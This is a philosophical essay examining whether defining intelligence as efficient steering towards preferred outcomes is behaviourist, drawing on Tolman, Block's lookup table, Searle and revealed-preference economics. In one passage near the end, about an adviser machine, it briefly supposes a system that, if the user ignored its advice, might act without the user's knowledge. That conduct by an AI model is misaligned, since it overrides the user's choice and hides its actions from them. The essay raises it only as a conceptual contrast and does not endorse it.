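Ryle also argued against the idea that intelligence is a hidden process behind the behaviour. If a person could act intelligently only by first planning intelligently, the planning would itself need an intelligent plan, and so on for ever. This argument is a problem for the reader who said that intelligence is "being inside the mind". But the regress stops if the planning consists of steps that take no intelligence, like those in a chess program, which adds numbers and keeps the larger total.

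One of the two main objections philosophers have raised to defining mental states by behaviour is that the definitions are circular. Geach and Chisholm argued that a translation of "believes" has to mention wanting, which is another mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a behaviourist might have to translate many mental terms at once.

The other objection concerns causes. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, gives the example of Brad, who keeps behaving jealously. We would normally say he does this because he feels jealous, not because he is rehearsing a part in a play. But if his jealousy is the same thing as his tendency to behave this way, it can't cause that tendency, since nothing causes itself.

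A purely dispositional definition of intelligence has a similar weakness. If intelligence is a disposition to steer well, then "Kasparov won because he is more intelligent" explains about as much as "the sugar dissolved because it is soluble". It rules out other explanations, such as his opponent having flu, and implies that he will probably win again. But to learn what produced the winning moves, you have to ask how he thinks.

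### Tolman's rats

The American psychologist Edward Tolman called himself a behaviourist but thought purpose was too useful an idea to abandon. In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), he defined purpose by what an observer can see. An animal with a purpose persists until it reaches a certain end. If blocked, it tries other ways, and over repeated attempts it settles on the more efficient ones. Tolman called this readiness to learn "docility".

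A rat that backs out of a blind alley, tries another and eventually reaches the food has persisted. If it makes fewer wrong turns the next day, it has also shown docility. A pinball persists in a sense, but it never learns a quicker way down, so it fails Tolman's test. An ordinary thermostat also fails, because it can correct the temperature for years without getting better at it.

Tolman is the behaviourist closest to Yudkowsky. Both identify a goal by the ending that stays the same while the route varies, and Tolman's second condition brings in efficiency. That condition also helps infer preferences, because the end an animal pursues is the one it gets better at reaching. An ordinary coin never gets better at producing any particular string, so it doesn't count as pursuing one. But the condition can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner, since a rat that hated food and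 planned to get what it hated would learn the same route.

Tolman's experiments made it hard for him to limit his account to behaviour. In the best known, published in 1930, he and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day and counted each rat's wrong turnings. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* labels all three groups as hungry, so they differed only in when they found food.

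- The first group found food at the end of the maze every day, and its errors fell steadily.
- The second group never found food. It improved a little but went on making many errors.
- The third group found no food for ten days and then found it every day from day 11. Its errors dropped sharply on day 12.

According to Macmillan's textbook summary *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food from the start, and continued to do so.

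The rats in the third group first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so they had received only one reward before their run on day 12. If rewards gradually strengthen the turns that lead to them, these rats should have performed on day 12 like the first group on day 2, after its first reward. Instead they performed like the first group after 11 rewards. So they must have learned most of the maze during the days without food, when their behaviour gave little sign of it.

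A defender of reinforcement could say that leaving the maze was itself a small reward. That might explain why the second group improved a little, but it doesn't explain a sudden drop after one meal.

The rats had to retain information about the maze's layout from the first ten days to the twelfth. According to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, Tolman's explanation was that they had formed a "cognitive map". The experiment is much better evidence that the rats stored something than that they stored a map, because a rat could do equally well with a list of expectations about which turn leads to which corner.

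Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, repeats Gerd Sommerhoff's point that if you flood a maze that a rat has mastered, the rat will swim to the food. So the rat must have learned more than a chain of leg movements. In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout route, then blocked it and offered 18 new paths. The most popular path, chosen by about 36 per cent of the rats, led almost straight to where the food had been. A lamp near the food may have helped them.

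Tolman always used behaviour as his evidence. In 1938, he wrote that psychologists could investigate everything important in psychology by studying what determines a rat's choice at a fork in a maze. But his findings there gave him reason to believe in something inside the rat. Anyone who scored the third group's runs on day 10 would have misjudged how well those rats could steer towards food, because they already had an ability that they had no reason to use.

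### Torpedoes and compass needles

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to establish purpose as a legitimate scientific concept for machines as well as animals. Their method, which they called "behavioristic", was to study an object's output and how it depends on the input, leaving out the object's structure.

They call behaviour active if the object supplies its own energy and passive if it doesn't, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches some definite relation to another object or event. The behaviour of a torpedo that seeks out a ship is purposeful in this sense, but a clock's is not, because its orderly running isn't directed at any final condition.

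The torpedo works by negative feedback: the remaining error controls what it does next. If it drifts to the left of the ship, signals from the ship turn it to the right. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for feedback to correct the strike once it has begun. Some purposeful behaviour also involves prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

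If a machine guided by feedback overshoots and then corrects too strongly, it will overshoot further on the other side, and its swings will get wider. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same thing in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control this kind of feedback. Like Tolman, they started from outward behaviour and arrived at a hypothesis about what happens inside.

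The patient also shows that an action can have a purpose without achieving it. The spilled water would score very low on Yudkowsky's formula, but anyone watching the hand can tell what the patient is trying to do.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defend it by pointing to voluntary action. When we pick up a glass, we choose the purpose and not the individual muscle movements, so they argue that the purpose is "a physiological fact" and not a matter of interpretation. This may well be true, but it is an odd defence because they have just promised to ignore the structure of what they study.

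The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the paper in his 1950 article *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He noted that, on the paper's definition of behaviour, a still object "behaves" if the things around it are moving. He also cited a compass needle, which swings back to north whenever somebody pushes it aside. He doubted that anyone could say which result is a machine's goal without implicitly relying on human purposes. On his view, a purpose requires a desire for something in the future and a belief, which may be tacit, that the behaviour will help bring it about.

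In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener classed the compass needle as passive. But von Glasersfeld reports that they also conceded it seemed desirable to regard the needle's motion as purposeful, with its resting position as the goal. This concedes too much, because a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl would then be purposeful too.

Von Glasersfeld thinks they could have avoided the concession. The external magnetic field determines where a compass needle points, just as the wind determines where a weathervane points. A feedback device, however, compares what it senses with a reference value of its own. If two thermostats are in the same room at 20°C, one set to 18°C and the other to 22°C, only the second will turn on the heating. This is a good answer to the compass example, but it puts the goal inside the device and so gives up the plan to leave out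 the object's structure.

The reply to Taylor contained another example, quoted in Living Control Systems' *The Engineering of Purpose*, in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. The question is whether it makes an important difference to our analysis if a human or a mechanism is steering. It probably makes no difference to predicting the next turn of the wheel. But if the man shouted that he wasn't the person the driver was looking for, that might save him from a human driver with a grudge, though not from a device that follows whatever is moving in front of it. The two drivers have different policies, and their difference in beliefs and desires shows only in situations other than the chase.

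Yudkowsky's formula doesn't require feedback, although the word "steering" suggests correction. A system can also steer by working everything out in advance and making no further observations, and it can score as many bits as one that corrects itself as it goes.

### Chomsky on stimuli and wanting

In 1959, the linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed *Verbal Behavior*, the book in which Skinner tried to explain speech by stimuli and reinforcement. If a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky pointed out that the person might equally have said that the painting was hanging too low or clashed with the wallpaper. We can always name a property that controlled the remark, but only after hearing it, so we can't use this kind of "stimulus" to predict what someone will say. Identifying the stimulus also depends on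 what was going on in the speaker.

Chomsky made a similar complaint about reinforcement. Skinner described people as reinforced by things that had not happened to them yet, or that never would. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become a scientific-sounding but no more precise way of saying that X wants or likes Y.

This is an early version of the problem with choosing a utility function to fit whatever an agent did. Skinner's account of conversation would probably fail Yudkowsky's message-length test.

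Chomsky's other objection was that children's linguistic abilities go far beyond their training. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, children of four or five can understand and produce an almost unlimited number of sentences they have never heard. They also learn words such as "house" without being rewarded each time they say them. Chomsky inferred that humans inherit an abstract grammar. That inference remains more controversial than his criticism of Skinner, because a child could have a rule for making new sentences without having inherited it. But she must have some rule of this kind, since a store of past responses wouldn't contain the new sentences.

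### Functionalism and the engine

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other inner states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behaviourist ideas survive in this view because behaviour is still part of what defines a mental state. Unlike behaviourists, functionalists also allow inner states to be causes and to appear in one another's definitions.

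A simple ticket machine illustrates the idea. Tickets cost £2, and the machine takes £1 and £2 coins. It has two states:

| State | £1 coin | £2 coin |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gives nothing, moves to B | Gives a ticket, stays in A |
| B | Gives a ticket, moves to A | Gives a ticket and £1 change, moves to A |

B is whatever state does the things in the second row, and either a cog or an electric charge could do them. You can't define either A or B without mentioning the other, but there is nothing wrong with defining them together. Functionalists deal with Geach and Chisholm's circle in the same way, by defining belief and desire together. They can also say that the machine gave a ticket for £1 because it was in state B, so they have an answer to the objection about Brad.

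Suppose a second machine remembers all the money it has ever kept and checks whether the total is an odd number of pounds. It responds to every sequence of coins exactly as the first machine does, but it has unlimited inner states instead of two. If only behaviour matters, the machines are alike, but a functionalist can say that they are in different states even though no customer could tell.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence with an engine, defining both by the work they do. The comparison classifies a whole system by its work and leaves its inner states unspecified, so it doesn't make them functionalists. A functionalist about belief also has to say how the belief interacts with desires, perceptions and other beliefs.

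The comparison does not make them behaviourists either. To call something an engine is to make a claim about what causes the motion. A cart pulled by a horse may move exactly like one with a motor, but it has no engine. So the comparison by itself is neither behaviourist nor functionalist. It fits both functionalism about beliefs and preferences and Ryle's view that these are dispositions.

The word "functional" can be confusing here because it has conflicting meanings. In Rosenblueth and colleagues' paper, a "functional" study looks inside the object, whereas Skinner's "functional analysis" relates behaviour to the environment and leaves out what is inside.

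### Preferences in the shops

Economists have had much the same argument about preferences. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that didn't rely on utility as something in their heads. He started from what they buy and required their choices to be consistent. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she must not buy the second on a day when she could afford the first.

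Suppose apples cost £1 each and loaves £2. A woman spends £10 on four apples and three loaves, though she could have had six apples and two loaves for the same money. The next week, apples cost £2 and loaves £1, so the first basket costs £11 and the second £14. If she now buys the second, she breaks Samuelson's condition, because she is turning down the basket she chose before even though it is the cheaper of the two. If her purchases satisfy a stronger condition that also covers chains of choices, an economist can summarise them with a ranking of baskets. Economists came to call this approach revealed preference.

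The economist Amartya Sen criticised the practice of reading preferences from choices in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), using the prisoner's dilemma as one example. Each of two prisoners would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept quiet than if both confessed. Suppose each keeps quiet because he feels he owes it to the other. An economist who reads preferences from choices will conclude that he prefers the longer sentence he is risking. On Sen's account, he wants a short sentence as much as anybody but doesn't act on that desire alone.

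In a later paper, Sen imagined a dinner guest who won't take the last apple from a bowl but will take one if there are two. If the only outcomes are "apple" and "no apple", his choices look inconsistent, because he chooses no apple in the first case and an apple in the second. They make sense if taking the last apple counts as a different outcome, but an observer has to know something about manners to see that it does. Sen also thought that economists exaggerated how hard it is to find out what people want by talking to them.

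According to Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), behaviourists hold that preferences and beliefs are nothing but constructs that redescribe what people do, whereas mentalists hold that they are real, like the electrons and electromagnetic fields that physicists can't observe directly. Dietrich and List say that behaviourism has gone out of fashion in psychology but is still influential in economics. They defend mentalism because they think it fits the best scientific practice.

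On the mentalist view, an economist could learn about preferences entirely from purchases without thinking that preferences are purchases, just as the geologist doesn't confuse seismograph readings with what they measure. The comparison with electrons doesn't prove that any particular preference exists, since a theory that includes it must still explain choices better than rival theories do.

Whether the steering definition is behaviourist depends largely on which of these notions of preference it uses. Suppose a man means to put sugar in his tea and picks up the salt by mistake. If his preferences are just his choices, he preferred salt and got what he wanted. Defining preferences this way may work for predicting sales, but it is useless for measuring intelligence, because it makes mistakes of this kind impossible.

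A more careful behaviourist would look at what the man does next. He grimaces, pours the tea away, makes another cup and reads the label on the jar. Tolman would say his persistence and learning show what he wanted. On this reading, preferences are dispositions that show in behaviour across many situations, and the steering definition treats them much as Ryle treated beliefs.

If preferences are inner states that cause behaviour, the man wanted sugar even if he left the room before tasting the tea. The definition is then functionalist or mentalist about preferences, and behaviour is only evidence of them. Two systems with the same policy could have different preferences and so different scores, as with the skilful planner and the perverse one.

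On another reading, a preference has to be a felt desire. Natural selection would then have no preferences, and Stockfish probably wouldn't either, but Yudkowsky plainly wants to say that both push outcomes up a ranking. His writing supports each of the two middle readings in different places. In his message-length test, a preference is a pattern in what a system does, but in the airport example he counts the friend's wish as part of the friend's initial state, which sounds more like a cause.

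| Claim | Is the steering definition committed to it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is the test of claims about minds (the loose sense) | Only in part | Outcomes are evidence of steering, but the cost of internal computation may be visible only from inside |
| Psychology should study only behaviour (Watson) | No | It defines a word and doesn't restrict what scientists may study |
| Inner states should not figure in explanations of behaviour (Skinner) | No | Yudkowsky explains good steering by how a mind works, and he counts the resources it uses |
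| Statements about minds translate into physical statements (Hempel) | No | It leaves "prefers" untranslated, though it is compatible with a translation |
| Mental words describe dispositions (Ryle) | For range, yes; for preferences, only on one reading | Range depends on what a system would do, but efficiency also depends on how it does it |
| Purpose is persistence towards an end and readiness to learn better routes (Tolman) | No, but it fits well | It offers a way to infer preferences, while a system that never learns can still score highly |
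| Purposeful behaviour depends on negative feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | No | The formula gives the same score to a system that plans everything in advance |
| Preferences are nothing but patterns of choice (revealed preference, on the behaviourist reading) | Only if "preference" means choice | That reading makes it impossible to choose something by mistake |

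## Lookup tables and machines that cannot act

If intelligence is a disposition, as Ryle thought, then two systems that would do the same thing in every situation must be equally intelligent. The American philosopher Ned Block denied this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he described a machine that would talk as sensibly as a person, whatever anyone said to it, and yet had no intelligence. Paralysed people and skilled pretenders raise the opposite problem, because they may be intelligent without showing it.

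### The definition Block attacked

Block wanted to refute the best behavioural definition of intelligence he could find, so he began by improving one based on the mathematician Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If intelligence is defined as passing this test, it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent. Defining it as a disposition to pass is better, because an unintelligent system could pass by luck and an intelligent one could fail on a bad day.

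The judge is still a weak point, since he may reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style or be fooled by a stupid one. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and assumed for the sake of argument that someone could define a "sensible" reply in purely behavioural terms. He doubted that anyone could, and called the assumption an enormous concession to behaviourism.

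His last change was to replace dispositions with capacities, because someone with a reason to play dumb isn't disposed to answer sensibly, even though she could. The final definition identifies conversational intelligence with the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks.

### A machine with every conversation in it

Block's argument against this definition goes as follows.

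1. If the definition is right, anything that can reply sensibly to whatever people say to it is intelligent.
2. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. In principle, a large and clever team could list all those in which one party's replies are sensible.
3. A very simple machine could use the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the interrogator's answer, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. This machine can reply sensibly to anything.
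4. The machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".
5. So the capacity isn't sufficient for intelligence, and the definition is wrong.

Block also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He admits he hasn't quite shown that the machine could match a real person. But we can imagine the programmers using a psychological theory to work out exactly what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would then give the same replies as she would, though only she would be thinking.

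The argument also applies to machines that do more than type. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures of a given size is finite, so the number of possible sequences of them in a given time is also finite. Programmers could in principle store a response to each sequence, which would produce a robot that acts like a person in every situation.

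The argument depends mostly on step 4. Block defends it with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games look brilliant until you learn his method. Block thinks our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performances that mislead in this way, so he isn't giving the word a new meaning. He also doesn't require every intelligent system to work as humans do. If we traded and made friends with Martians, and psychologists then found that their minds worked on very different principles from ours, he would think it chauvinistic to call them unintelligent. He rules out only processing as elementary as his machine's, and says he wishes he could explain better what "richness" it lacks.

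A behaviourist might reply that the machine's behaviour does show that it isn't intelligent, because it can't discuss this morning's news and it stops talking when the hour is up. Block answers that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. A behaviourist could say that people would go on talking for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored, but that describes their mental mechanisms, which behaviourists wanted to avoid.

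The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), noticed that the machine would also need realistic timing. If you ask Aunt Bertha for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203, the second answer should take her longer, so the table has to store a time for every keystroke. The judges also must not compare notes, because the same table would supply the answers in all their conversations.

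### How big the table is

Suppose a conversation is 1,000 characters long and uses 26 letters and a space. There are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, strings of that length. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ were a sensible conversation, a list of the sensible ones would have about 10⁴³¹ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's rough figure for an hour-long test is 10¹⁵⁰⁰, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities each.

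Block also describes a tree that stores just one reply to each thing the interrogator could say at each point. This saves a great deal of space, but not nearly enough. McDermott points out that the machine then needs to look up only the interrogator's remarks, because these determine its own. If the interrogator types half of the 1,000 characters, the table still needs 27⁵⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁷¹⁶. Limiting the vocabulary also leaves the table far too large. Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, calculates that twenty remarks of ten words each would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries even in Basic English, which has 850 words. A robot with a camera would need a larger table still, because a single picture with a million dots and 256 shades has about 10 to the power of 2.4 million possible versions.

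Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. The definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it. He adds that if matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head.

Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott discusses, argue that the table therefore matters only if Turing was trying to define thinking. If he meant only that machines that pass the test do in fact think, an impossible machine is no objection. This is a good defence of the test as evidence. Someone who has an hour's sensible conversation with a box on a desk can be sure, without opening it, that it doesn't contain Block's full table. It might contain a smaller table and some tricks like Weizenbaum's, which Block suggests could match an average, easily bored human. But the steering definition is a claim about what intelligence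 is, so Block's machine is a fair test of it.

### Whose intelligence is it?

Block argues that if people build a machine that can learn and solve problems, its intelligence is its own, not its programmers', just as your intelligence is your own although your parents did a lot to produce it. But if the lookup table makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun for that exact conversation.

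*GAZP vs. GLUT* (short for "Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle" and "Giant Lookup Table") asks a similar question about consciousness. A zombie here is something that behaves like a person but isn't conscious. A table that gives sensible answers about its inner life is extremely improbable, so Yudkowsky asks where the improbability came from. The obvious answer is that somebody filled in the table by running a model of a human brain on every possible input. (He adds that this would create vast numbers of people, some in extreme pain.) In that case the table is like a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because a conscious person is at the other end.

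A philosopher might say instead that the table came from a bin containing every possible table, in which case whatever picked out the right one is the source. If it really was pure chance, Yudkowsky thinks the table wouldn't be conscious, because "there's got to be more to it than inputs and outputs". So he was not a behaviourist about consciousness when he published this in April 2008, six months before the steering definition. He could still have been a behaviourist about intelligence, since a system might be intelligent without being conscious.

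The phone comparison works less well for intelligence. Block compares his machine to a two-way radio but points out that the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, whereas the programmers never do. A phone can't reply once it is cut off, but the table would keep replying even if all the programmers died. So the table itself has the capacity to reply, wherever that capacity came from. Its history can't be what makes it unintelligent either. Block says a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple.

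McDermott disputes step 4. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind, and we agree that it is intelligent. Programmers often speed up software by replacing calculations with stored results. For example, a program that multiplies whole numbers from 1 to 100 could look up the answers in a table of 10,000 products. McDermott argues that automatic changes of this kind could turn the model of a mind into Block's table, without anybody thinking up the replies. The table might then be an optimised version of an intelligent program, with the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan. He thinks people miss this because they look at the simple lookup routine instead of the whole table.

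This undermines the claim that the table's intelligence must belong to a team of writers. But the changes guarantee only that the replies stay the same, and the dispute is about whether that is enough for intelligence. The multiplication example suggests that something can get lost, since the faster program no longer multiplies anything. McDermott concludes only that we can't dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent.

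### Scoring the table

Suppose the goal is a sensible conversation, and only one in 10³⁰⁰ of a random typist's possible contributions would be sensible. Aunt Bertha and the table then score about 1,000 bits each. If they would give the same replies in every conversation, they also have the same range. Judged by optimisation power alone, they are therefore equally intelligent.

This assumes that the table has preferences. If a preference is a pattern in what a system does, the table has whatever preferences Bertha shows in conversation. If a preference must be an inner state that causes behaviour, the table probably has none, because nothing in it compares one ending with another. It would then get no score, but only someone who knew how it worked could tell.

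Dividing by resources has a larger effect. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) estimates that a brain's synapses store very roughly 10¹⁴ bits, so Bertha's 1,000 bits of optimisation come to about 10⁻¹¹ per bit of storage. The table has 10⁷¹⁶ entries, so it achieves less than 10⁻⁷¹³.

The efficiency condition excludes the table only if storage counts as a resource. To find a reply, the machine with the tree follows a single branch, perhaps taking one step for each character the interrogator types. That makes about 500 steps for the whole conversation, while Bertha's brain does an enormous amount of computation. If you divide performance by the number of steps, the table therefore rates as far more intelligent than Bertha.

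Readers have disagreed about what this shows. One thought that a giant lookup table would be extremely powerful but not truly intelligent, and took this as evidence that our concept of intelligence includes efficiency. Another was unimpressed by an example that can't exist, and said that if a table could cure cancer, write a prize-winning novel and take over the universe, he would happily call it extremely intelligent.

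Yudkowsky's efficiency condition concedes Block's point. If two systems with the same policy can differ in intelligence because one needs far more storage, then intelligence isn't just a matter of behaviour. Block had already heard a similar proposal from Dennett at a conference in 1978. Dennett suggested that sensible replies show intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block replied, correctly, that this concedes psychologism, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system.

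Block's other objections to the amendment are less of a problem for Yudkowsky. Block said that if a system only has to postpone the explosion, some version of his table might qualify, and that if it has to avoid the explosion completely, people might not qualify. Yudkowsky divides by resources instead of setting a threshold, so a wasteful system just gets a lower score. Block also called the amendment ad hoc, but Yudkowsky had other reasons for including efficiency, such as explaining why an engineer is more intelligent than natural selection.

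Block's view and the steering definition still differ on which internal features matter for intelligence. Block imagines a robot with a computer that contains a complete description of your psychology. The computer works out what you would do and makes the robot do it. He then replaces the computer with a tiny person who reads only Chinese and has the description in a Chinese manual. The robot says "Heraclitus" when asked for its favourite philosopher, although the person inside understands neither the question nor the answer. Block thinks such robots are arguably unintelligent but admits that his argument is incomplete. Under the steering definition, the robot with the computer is as intelligent as you are if the computer uses no more resources than your brain, because efficiency depends on how much processing a system needs, not what kind.

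### The Chinese room

The tiny person resembles the man in John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. The man knows only English, but he follows a rulebook to write answers in Chinese that look like a native speaker's. Searle concludes that neither the man nor the whole room understands Chinese.

Choi argues that the rulebook must contain general rules for multiplying and carrying, and that a book with such rules "knows" arithmetic. People can ask arithmetic questions in Chinese, so the book must be able to answer them, and a finite book cannot list the answers to infinitely many multiplication problems.

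To measure the difference, Choi defines a system's intelligence density as

log₂ N ÷ C,

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce (none of which helps to predict another) and C is the length in bits of a complete description of the system. A table of products from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 has 81 entries of about 7 bits, or 567 bits in all. Choi takes N to be 81, which gives a density of 0.011. (Only 36 of the products are different, so 0.009 would be more accurate.) With about 100 more bits of rules, the system can multiply numbers of any length. For pairs of 100-digit numbers its density is about 1, and it goes on rising as the numbers get longer. For ever larger tables the density falls towards zero, and Choi applies the same calculation to Block's machine.

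The argument from infinity doesn't apply to Block's machine, because nobody can ask infinitely many different sums in an hour. Choi accepts that the challenge still applies to conversations of limited length and uses the density to answer it. But nobody can calculate the density without knowing how long the system's description is, so relying on it means making the same concession to Block as relying on the efficiency condition.

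The formula also doesn't account for whether an output is useful or hard to find. A program that repeats whatever number you type has a short, fixed description and can produce an unlimited number of independent outputs, so its density rises without limit, as the multiplication program's does.

### Deep Blue and the tree

A system might also be intelligent but unable to act. Readers joked about how anyone would tell a Deep Blue that could not act from an inert metal box. One said a tree near their home was an excellent chess player but had no way to communicate. Another claimed to be able to teach any deciduous tree, except the really dumb ones, to play like a grandmaster if it had a way to communicate.

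If skill counts even when it can have no effect, it is unclear why we shouldn't attribute it to trees. A policy determines a system's actions, so a system that can't act at all has the same policy as a metal box.

One answer is that a disposition still counts when something blocks it. A glass packed in foam won't break if you drop it, but it is still brittle, because it would break without the foam. Similarly, Deep Blue and the tree differ even before anyone connects a screen to them, because strong moves would appear on Deep Blue's screen and nothing would appear on the tree's.

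This seems right, but it needs a limit on what we may add. If you attach a chess computer to the tree, the combination will play very well. Block discusses a similar problem in a footnote about Jimmy Carter. Surgeons might conceivably have given Carter a womb, but it doesn't follow that the actual Carter has the capacity to bear children. For Deep Blue, a fair attachment passes on the machine's moves without choosing them. A screen meets this condition, since it would display a weak program's blunders just as accurately. But somebody has to connect the screen to the right circuit, which takes some knowledge of how Deep Blue works.

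### Super-Spartans

In *Brains and Behavior* (1965), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam attacks logical behaviourism, the view that talk about minds is really talk about actual or possible behaviour. He imagines a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They feel pain and dislike it, but they mention it only in pleasant, well-modulated voices. After millions of years, their children are born sharing this ideal, so nobody in the community ever winces. Block describes a stricter version, in which the sufferers have none of the dispositions that behaviourists associate with pain.

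Suppose we persuade one super-Spartan to give up the ideal. He starts to wince and reports that his pain is no worse than before. A behaviourist could take this as proof that the whole community already had the right dispositions. Putnam objects that, on this view, if this one man had never lived, it would have been wrong to say the others felt pain, which is absurd.

He compares pain to a disease. After the discovery of the polio virus, doctors decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The disease causes the symptoms and isn't made up of them, so either can occur without the other. If intelligence is related to behaviour in the same way, Block's machine behaves intelligently without being intelligent.

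Blocked dispositions help a behaviourist less here than they did with Deep Blue. A super-Spartan would wince if he gave up his ideal, but an ideal is itself a mental state, so the definition is again circular in the way Geach and Chisholm described. Block's capacities avoid this circularity because the definition includes inner states but describes them physically. A paralysed woman has the capacity to answer sensibly because she would do so if her nerves worked, and a pretender has it because he would do so if the part of his brain that controls his motives were in a different state. Block expected some readers to think this concedes too much for a genuine behaviourist, and they would have a good case. Anyone using the definition has to decide which parts of the brain to imagine changing, since with enough changes anybody could answer anything.

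A good enough actor could fake pain without feeling any, but it seems only an intelligent person could keep up a perfect pretence of intelligence. The standard objections therefore left open the possibility that the right behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, even if it isn't necessary. Block devised his machine to rule out that possibility.

Pretenders cause less trouble for the steering definition than for a behavioural one. Suppose a strong chess player wants everybody to think she is a beginner, so she loses every game as a beginner would. She looks hopeless if we count her wins, but she does very well if we score her by what she wants, and losing believably to a real beginner may take considerable skill. The definition can give the right answer, but a spectator who sees only her games won't know which ranking of outcomes to score her by.

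A completely paralysed person is a harder case, because her efforts have no effect on whether her wishes come true. She scores above chance only if we count what she would achieve if she could move or speak.

### The adviser with no goal of its own

The reader who asked about Deep Blue also described an adviser that works out what a user wants and explains how to get it. The reader thought this adviser was intelligent, even though it has no target of its own.

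Yudkowsky's formula can measure how good the advice is, because it works for plans as well as outcomes. If a user has 65,536 equally weighted plans to choose from and the adviser recommends the sixteenth best, the advice scores 12 bits. The calculation uses the user's preferences and doesn't require the adviser to have any.

But a high score of this kind isn't enough to show intelligence. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky also counts a Toyota Corolla as an optimised object because it helps people get what they want, but a Corolla isn't intelligent. The adviser differs from the car by finding new plans for new users, whereas the car's designers did their optimising before it left the factory. However good a printed guidebook's recommendations are, its writers also did their work in advance.

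You could also say that the adviser has the goal of giving its users good plans. If it recommends pepperoni to Alice and pineapple to Bob, and does equally well for thousands of others, this goal describes its behaviour much more briefly than a list of everything it told them. Anyone who thinks preferences are patterns in behaviour can therefore say that the adviser has one. Someone who thinks they are inner causes would want to know how the adviser chooses its recommendations. The reader may also have meant that the machine has no desires of its own in any sense.

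Even if the adviser has this goal, it may not steer anything beyond the conversation. If the user ignored its advice, a machine whose goal was the user's success might argue, offer a second plan or act without the user's knowledge. The reader's machine can give its answer and stop. It corrects mistakes while searching for a plan, but does nothing afterwards to make the plan succeed.

So the adviser is a counterexample to the claim that an intelligent system must steer the world towards outcomes it prefers. The easiest fix is to let anyone rank the outcomes, much as Legg and Hutter's environments supply the goals for their agents. Intelligence would then be the ability to find efficient ways of reaching highly ranked outcomes, whoever ranks them and whoever acts on the answer.

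## Testing for agency by intervening or by looking inside

If anyone can choose how to rank the outcomes, very simple objects can get high scores. Suppose an open bottle of water has a 1-in-1,024 chance of still being full after a year on a shelf, while a capped bottle is almost certain to be. If the ranking comes from someone who wants the bottle to stay full, the cap scores 10 bits without using any energy.

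### The bottle cap and the liver

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Daniel Filan used this example against definitions that compare what happens when a system is present with what would happen if it didn't exist or did something random. He counts Yudkowsky's definition among them. He thinks the cap is just a rigid object, and that its designer did the optimising.

Filan concedes that the bottle cap is a weak counterexample to Yudkowsky, whose message-length test excludes it because "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more briefly than any goal does. But he is uneasy about relying on this, because a system that pursues a goal badly, in complicated ways that can be predicted from its source code, should surely still count as an optimiser.

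His second example is his own liver, which is too complicated to describe briefly. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer. Judged by comparison with its absence, the liver is very good at optimising his bank balance, but nobody thinks this is what livers do.

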